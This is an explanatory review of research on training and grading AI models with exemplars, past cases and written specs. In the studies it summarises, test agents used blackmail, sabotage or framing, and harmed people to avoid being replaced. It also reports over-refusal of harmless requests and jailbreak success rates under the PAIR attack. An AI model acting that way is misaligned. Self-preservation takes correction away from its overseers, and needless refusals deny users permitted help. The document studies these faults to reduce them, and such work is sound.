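### Past decisions instead of guidelines

One early experiment replaced written rules entirely with past decisions. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a three-step method that Chen and Zhang first proposed in 2023. A program retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A person or a model then marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable. The program adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the precedent most similar to the new case.

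In one task, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the other, they rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from people with similar experience of online abuse. A comparison group got the community's published rules or the original rating instructions instead of past cases. The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose when past cases replaced guidelines.

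| Whose decisions | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had often seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters whom toxic posts had also targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, although the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from only ten comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that cases helped less on r/AmItheAsshole because its moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments.

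The past cases and the answers counted as correct came from the same moderators, so the cases revealed habits that the published rules leave out. Precedents are partly meant to do this, but it means the experiment measured how well people and models could predict a community's decisions, including its mistakes. If a developer's past answers are often wrong, a model given them as examples would reproduce the errors.

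### Why a vote beat people's own verdicts

After marking the precedents, the human participants gave their own verdicts, which could differ from the precedents. In four of the five groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read the guidelines. The gains in the table appeared only when the program counted the cases a person had marked instead of using their verdict. The reverse was true on r/AmItheAsshole, where people's own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of guideline readers.

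People could apparently recognize a similar case and still not follow it, much as the American judges discussed a precedent that seemed not to affect their decisions. Somebody should therefore read any conversation where the score contradicts the exemplars that graders said apply.

The prompt for GPT-4 Turbo gave the model a past comment along with the moderator's decision on it, then asked whether the comment was relevant. A model that was already likely to remove the new comment could have picked precedents that supported removal. Hiding the decisions until the model had chosen its precedents would be an easy way to rule this out.

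GPT-4 Turbo also saw only one past case at a time, because Chen and Zhang could not fit all the cases into a single prompt. The order of the cases therefore couldn't matter, and the model never had to reconcile conflicting cases, since the vote did that afterwards. Neither their study nor the later comparisons of rules and cases below test order or contradiction within a prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a developer could easily test this by giving a model the shopkeeper and station-manager exemplars together, in both orders, and asking the museum guard's question. If the answer changes with the order, the model is responding to position rather than to any difference between the cases.

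### How many examples, and which ones

Chen and Zhang recalculated their results using only the closest one, three, five or ten cases. Accuracy levelled off at about three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten for r/Games. No difference between one number of cases and the next was statistically significant. With one or three cases the results were erratic, probably because a single irrelevant case could decide the outcome. Chen and Zhang varied how many cases the program retrieved but not how many it searched, so the results don't show what happens as a store grows from 100 exemplars to 10,000.

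The relevance of examples may matter more than their number. Randomly chosen examples made GPT-5-mini worse in Demir and Canbaz's citator test, perhaps because examples about unrelated disputes misled it about what to look for.

Choosing by similarity alone has a weakness too, because the closest cases may be near copies of one another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAlign*, avoid this with an older formula from search engines. They use it to pick past attacks for a model that is planning a new one. Each candidate example *e* gets the score

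λ · sim(*e*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*e*, *e′*)

where *q* is the new situation, *e′* ranges over the examples already chosen, and λ sets how much relevance counts against variety. The same formula could choose exemplars for a grader. Once it had chosen the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting, it would probably pass over the bookseller who asks about stolen books and take the station manager instead.

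### Long rules against short rules with cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of safety prompt. One gave detailed rules and required the model to cite the relevant ones before answering. The other gave a few general instructions, such as to consider social norms and the law, along with illustrative cases. The paper tested Deepthought-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, and two sizes of Llama 3. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request.

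| Model | No safety prompt | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

The prompt with cases beat the detailed rules on all three models, but both Llama models were safest with neither cases nor detailed rules. Jin and colleagues think that a long list of hazards draws a model's attention to the listed ones and away from the rest. It can also lead a model to treat harmless wording as dangerous. One safe request was about how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and the word "eliminate" alone may prompt a refusal.

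The two prompts differed in length as well as in whether they had cases. Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage to the combination of simple rules and cases, but their results can't show how much each contributed. Testing the short rules alone would show what the cases added, and testing the detailed rules with cases would show whether cases can make up for the weaknesses of a long rulebook. The second test would be more useful to OpenAI, whose spec has both detailed rules and examples.

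### How differently models read one rule

Model judges often disagree even without examples. He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one on equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

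They measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*)

where P(*y*) is the share of judges who gave verdict *y*. For a yes-or-no verdict, D is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if the judges split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives about 0.41.

The first remedy tried was to tell the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from American law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, giving all the judges the same strategy usually reduced disagreement. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule on humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly. Because the models still disagreed on some rules, a developer that swaps its grader for another company's model could change its scores without changing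 the spec.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. A single model read each rule in the 12 ways, acting as a panel of 12 interpreters. A smaller model received the rule and three conversations that had divided the panel, then proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process until the improvement became negligible. He and colleagues also trained a rewriting model, rewarding agreement and penalizing large edits. They tested the new wordings on 5,000 other conversations.

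| Original rule, shortened | Revision, shortened | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
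| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first three turn a duty into a prohibition. A strict reader could fail a soup recipe under the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while every reader would pass it under the new one. This probably accounts for much of the improvement, since few everyday conversations involve torture. But a reply that describes slavery without criticizing it could now pass too. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent.

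Instead of revising the rule, a developer could keep the original wording and add an example in which the approved answer to a request for soup is simply a recipe. He et al. didn't compare the two approaches. They used hard cases to improve the rule but didn't include those cases in it, so their experiment shows how cases can help someone edit a rule, but not how they affect a judge who later applies it.

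### Training a model on the text of a spec

For most of the history of chat models, developers used written rules only to produce or score training examples, and the model never saw the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for teaching the rules directly, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
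2. Give it a safety-related request, with the relevant part of the spec in its system prompt, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Have a second model that can read the spec score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the spec from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model's scores serve as rewards.

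After step 4, the model has to recall the spec because the text is no longer in its prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic site, so that the police can't find the owner. The model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries vague. It reports that o1, the first model trained on the text of its spec, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other companies' models while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar safety problems. But o1 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4o didn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much the text of the spec contributed.

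Other researchers have used the method on weaker models, with a stronger model supplying the reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) did this with about 1,000 examples. Its policies covered eight categories of risk and drew on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The examples improved safety by an average of 40 percent across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning scores by about 1 percent.

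### Generating pairs from a spec

SpecAlign produces pairs of good and bad answers, much like the pairs in OpenAI's spec. Wang and colleagues took rules from that spec and sampled ten small specs from them, each with 8 to 13 rules in a fixed order of priority. One model plans an attack on a spec, a second writes a request meant to provoke a violation, a third answers it, and a fourth judges the answer. They make up to five attempts. When an answer breaks a rule, the program has the model in training write a compliant answer to the same request and stores the two as a pair. Training then makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

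Each spec yielded 277 to 720 pairs, at about four cents per pair. Wang and colleagues trained three open models separately on each spec and measured how well the models followed it on new requests.

| Model | Average compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose for every spec and every model. SpecAlign also beat two other ways of generating data on Llama 3.1, and two other training algorithms that used SpecAlign's own pairs. The models mostly became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Most scores on those side tests move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests that each test had only 59 prompts and that a five-point change would reflect three of them.

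Which model wrote the bad answers also mattered. A robust model such as GPT-5.2 rarely broke the rules, so it produced few pairs. GLM-4.7 broke them more often, and the wording of its bad answers was closer to that of the compliant ones. Close pairs should help a model learn which difference matters. A person writing exemplars could create such pairs by starting from the approved answer and changing only what is needed to break the rule.

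All the new requests tested the small spec the model had trained on. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained on ten rules follows an eleventh, or how well the method works on a spec of 405 clauses, where many more rules can conflict.

### Answers with and without reasons

Jin and colleagues also ran a training experiment with 500 harmful requests. One version of the data paired each request with the same short refusal. Other versions gave reasoning based on either the detailed rules or the short rules with cases. In another, the model wrote its own reasoning and learned from rewards. The table shows how often the PAIR attack succeeded after training.

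| Training | Llama 3 8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% |
| Fixed refusals | 37% | 51% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning from short rules and cases | 30% | 79% |
| Rewards, with short rules and cases | 20% | 76% |

On Deepthought-8B, the fixed refusals gave by far the best protection, but models trained on them also refused many harmless requests. The reward version avoided this problem. On a set of safe requests that look dangerous, Llama 3 complied 88.0 percent of the time before training and 89.1 percent after.

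That result is a little surprising, because every training request deserved a refusal. The model lost a point for complying, got nothing for refusing without reasons and gained a point for refusing with reasons, whatever they were. It could have earned the maximum reward by refusing everything with a sentence of explanation. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model probably prevented that, so rewarding explanations may not be enough to stop a model from refusing too much.

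Jin and colleagues also tried pairs in which the good answer gave reasons and the bad answer was a bare refusal. Models trained on these pairs refused fewer safe requests than models trained only on the good answers, but they usually gave in to attacks more often. They had apparently learned to avoid refusals in general, not only unexplained ones. An example that marks "I can't help with that" as wrong carries the same risk unless a second example shows when a refusal is right.

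*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic on agents that could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Before fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of tests. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered this only to 15 percent. When the researchers regenerated the answers so that the model took the same right actions but also explained the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

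A much smaller and less similar set of conversations, in which the user has the dilemma and the model gives advice, did even better. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1 percent. Reaching that rate with the original kind of scenario took about 85 million tokens. The model also behaved better in a broader test that resembled neither set. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. As the last step in writing them, Claude revised each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

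This is good evidence for including reasons in examples, but the answers with explanations were probably better in other ways too. The tests also concern dramatic misconduct, so they don't show whether an explanation helps a model decide something minor, such as whether to fix a missing colon.

### What an example teaches depends on what came before

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical examples can teach different lessons. They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one spec the reason was a liking for affordable things, and in the other it was a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the copy trained on the affordability spec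 preferred affordable art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

The cheese conversations, like the tobacco exemplar in OpenAI's spec, gave approved answers without indicating how broadly they apply. The documents supplied that information. Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents that discover a plan to replace them and could do harm to prevent it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
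|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combination.

They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added reasons, and a third added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. Reasons worked better against one fault, in which a model cites its own safety policy to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20 percent with the rules alone to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. An exemplar can supply both, since its facts work like a subrule and it records a reason.

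OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is a reason for caution about training on documents. It followed up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that training on fictional accounts of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changed a model's behavior. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 such documents, then put it through reasoning training. The good and bad documents still led to different answers on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents. The difference mostly disappeared on realistic conversations and agent tasks, and on one test the model trained on accounts of badly behaved AI did better.

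The two results are compatible. OpenAI's documents told stories about AI systems in general, whereas Li's explained a particular spec, and the models then trained on examples of how to follow it. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. But Li and colleagues didn't put their models through long reasoning training afterwards, which is when OpenAI saw the effect fade. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning.

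### Adding more examples

More training examples usually help, but each increase helps less. Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models first trained on documents about the spec did better at every dataset size, and matched the others with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. With the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions even without the documents, if the conversations included reasoning. The test was by then too easy to show any further difference.

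The number of pairs was also a poor predictor of improvement in SpecAlign. All three models improved less on the spec with the most pairs, 720, than on one with 466. The specs contained different rules, so the number of pairs may not explain the difference. In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues varied the mix of spec pairs and ordinary instruction data. Compliance peaked at three parts spec pairs to one part ordinary data, and fell when they increased the share of pairs further.

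These experiments measured how often models gave the right answer, not how consistently they answered similar requests. He and colleagues measured agreement, but they changed the rules and the reading instructions without adding exemplars. A developer could combine the two designs by giving that study's panel of judges 0, 5, 50 and 500 exemplars for the same rule and recording accuracy and entropy at each size. Some of the larger sets should contain a few contradictory exemplars, since real ones will. If accuracy levels off while disagreement starts to rise, the set has probably grown too large for its maintainers to keep consistent.

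Training order also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* found that documents changed the base model's behavior more when researchers introduced them later in training. If exemplars work the same way, those a developer adds last could outweigh older ones, even if nobody intended that.

### Withdrawing an example from a trained model

Deliberative alignment depends on a model continuing to follow text that is no longer in its prompt, so deleting an exemplar from a spec does not change a model already trained on it. The exemplar may also have been used to generate other training data. To write their advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and had Claude generate situations from them. If Anthropic withdrew one section, it would also have to find every conversation that came from it, which is easy if each conversation is labeled with its source and very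 hard otherwise.

The surest remedy is to repeat the training without the exemplar, starting from a copy of the model saved before that training. For a small spec, a full new set of pairs would cost between about $11 and $28 at SpecAlign's prices, not counting the training itself. Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to adapt quickly when a spec changes, but they started from the original model for each of their ten specs. They didn't take a model trained on one spec and retrain it on a successor, as a developer with a deployed model would be tempted to do.

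Training on a corrected example is cheaper than starting again, but it may fix only the request in that example. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their test improved the test score without making the model behave much better elsewhere. A withdrawn example could also keep affecting how the model answers requests that don't resemble it, as the cheese conversations affected opinions about politics. If a developer withdraws an example of refusing a question about pickpockets and trains the model to answer it, the model may still be too suspicious of museum guards.

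Developers also can't count on later training to erase the effects of an example, since some effects faded in OpenAI's experiment but others lasted in Anthropic's. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained with deliberative alignment to their base models, which suggests that later training can leave earlier learned behavior in place.

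Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. None of the training experiments above tested this on an exemplar. Anthropic has studied a related approach that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch off. This approach might work for an exemplar about a narrow technical subject, but it seems less promising for one about honesty or tone, because that kind is supposed to affect answers on every subject.

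A developer could test any of these methods by training two copies of a model on the same data, except that only one copy gets the exemplar. The developer would then withdraw the exemplar from that copy and compare the two on the exemplar's own request, similar requests, and a sample of unrelated ones. If the copies still differ on the similar requests, the exemplar is still affecting the model's decisions, whatever its status in the spec.
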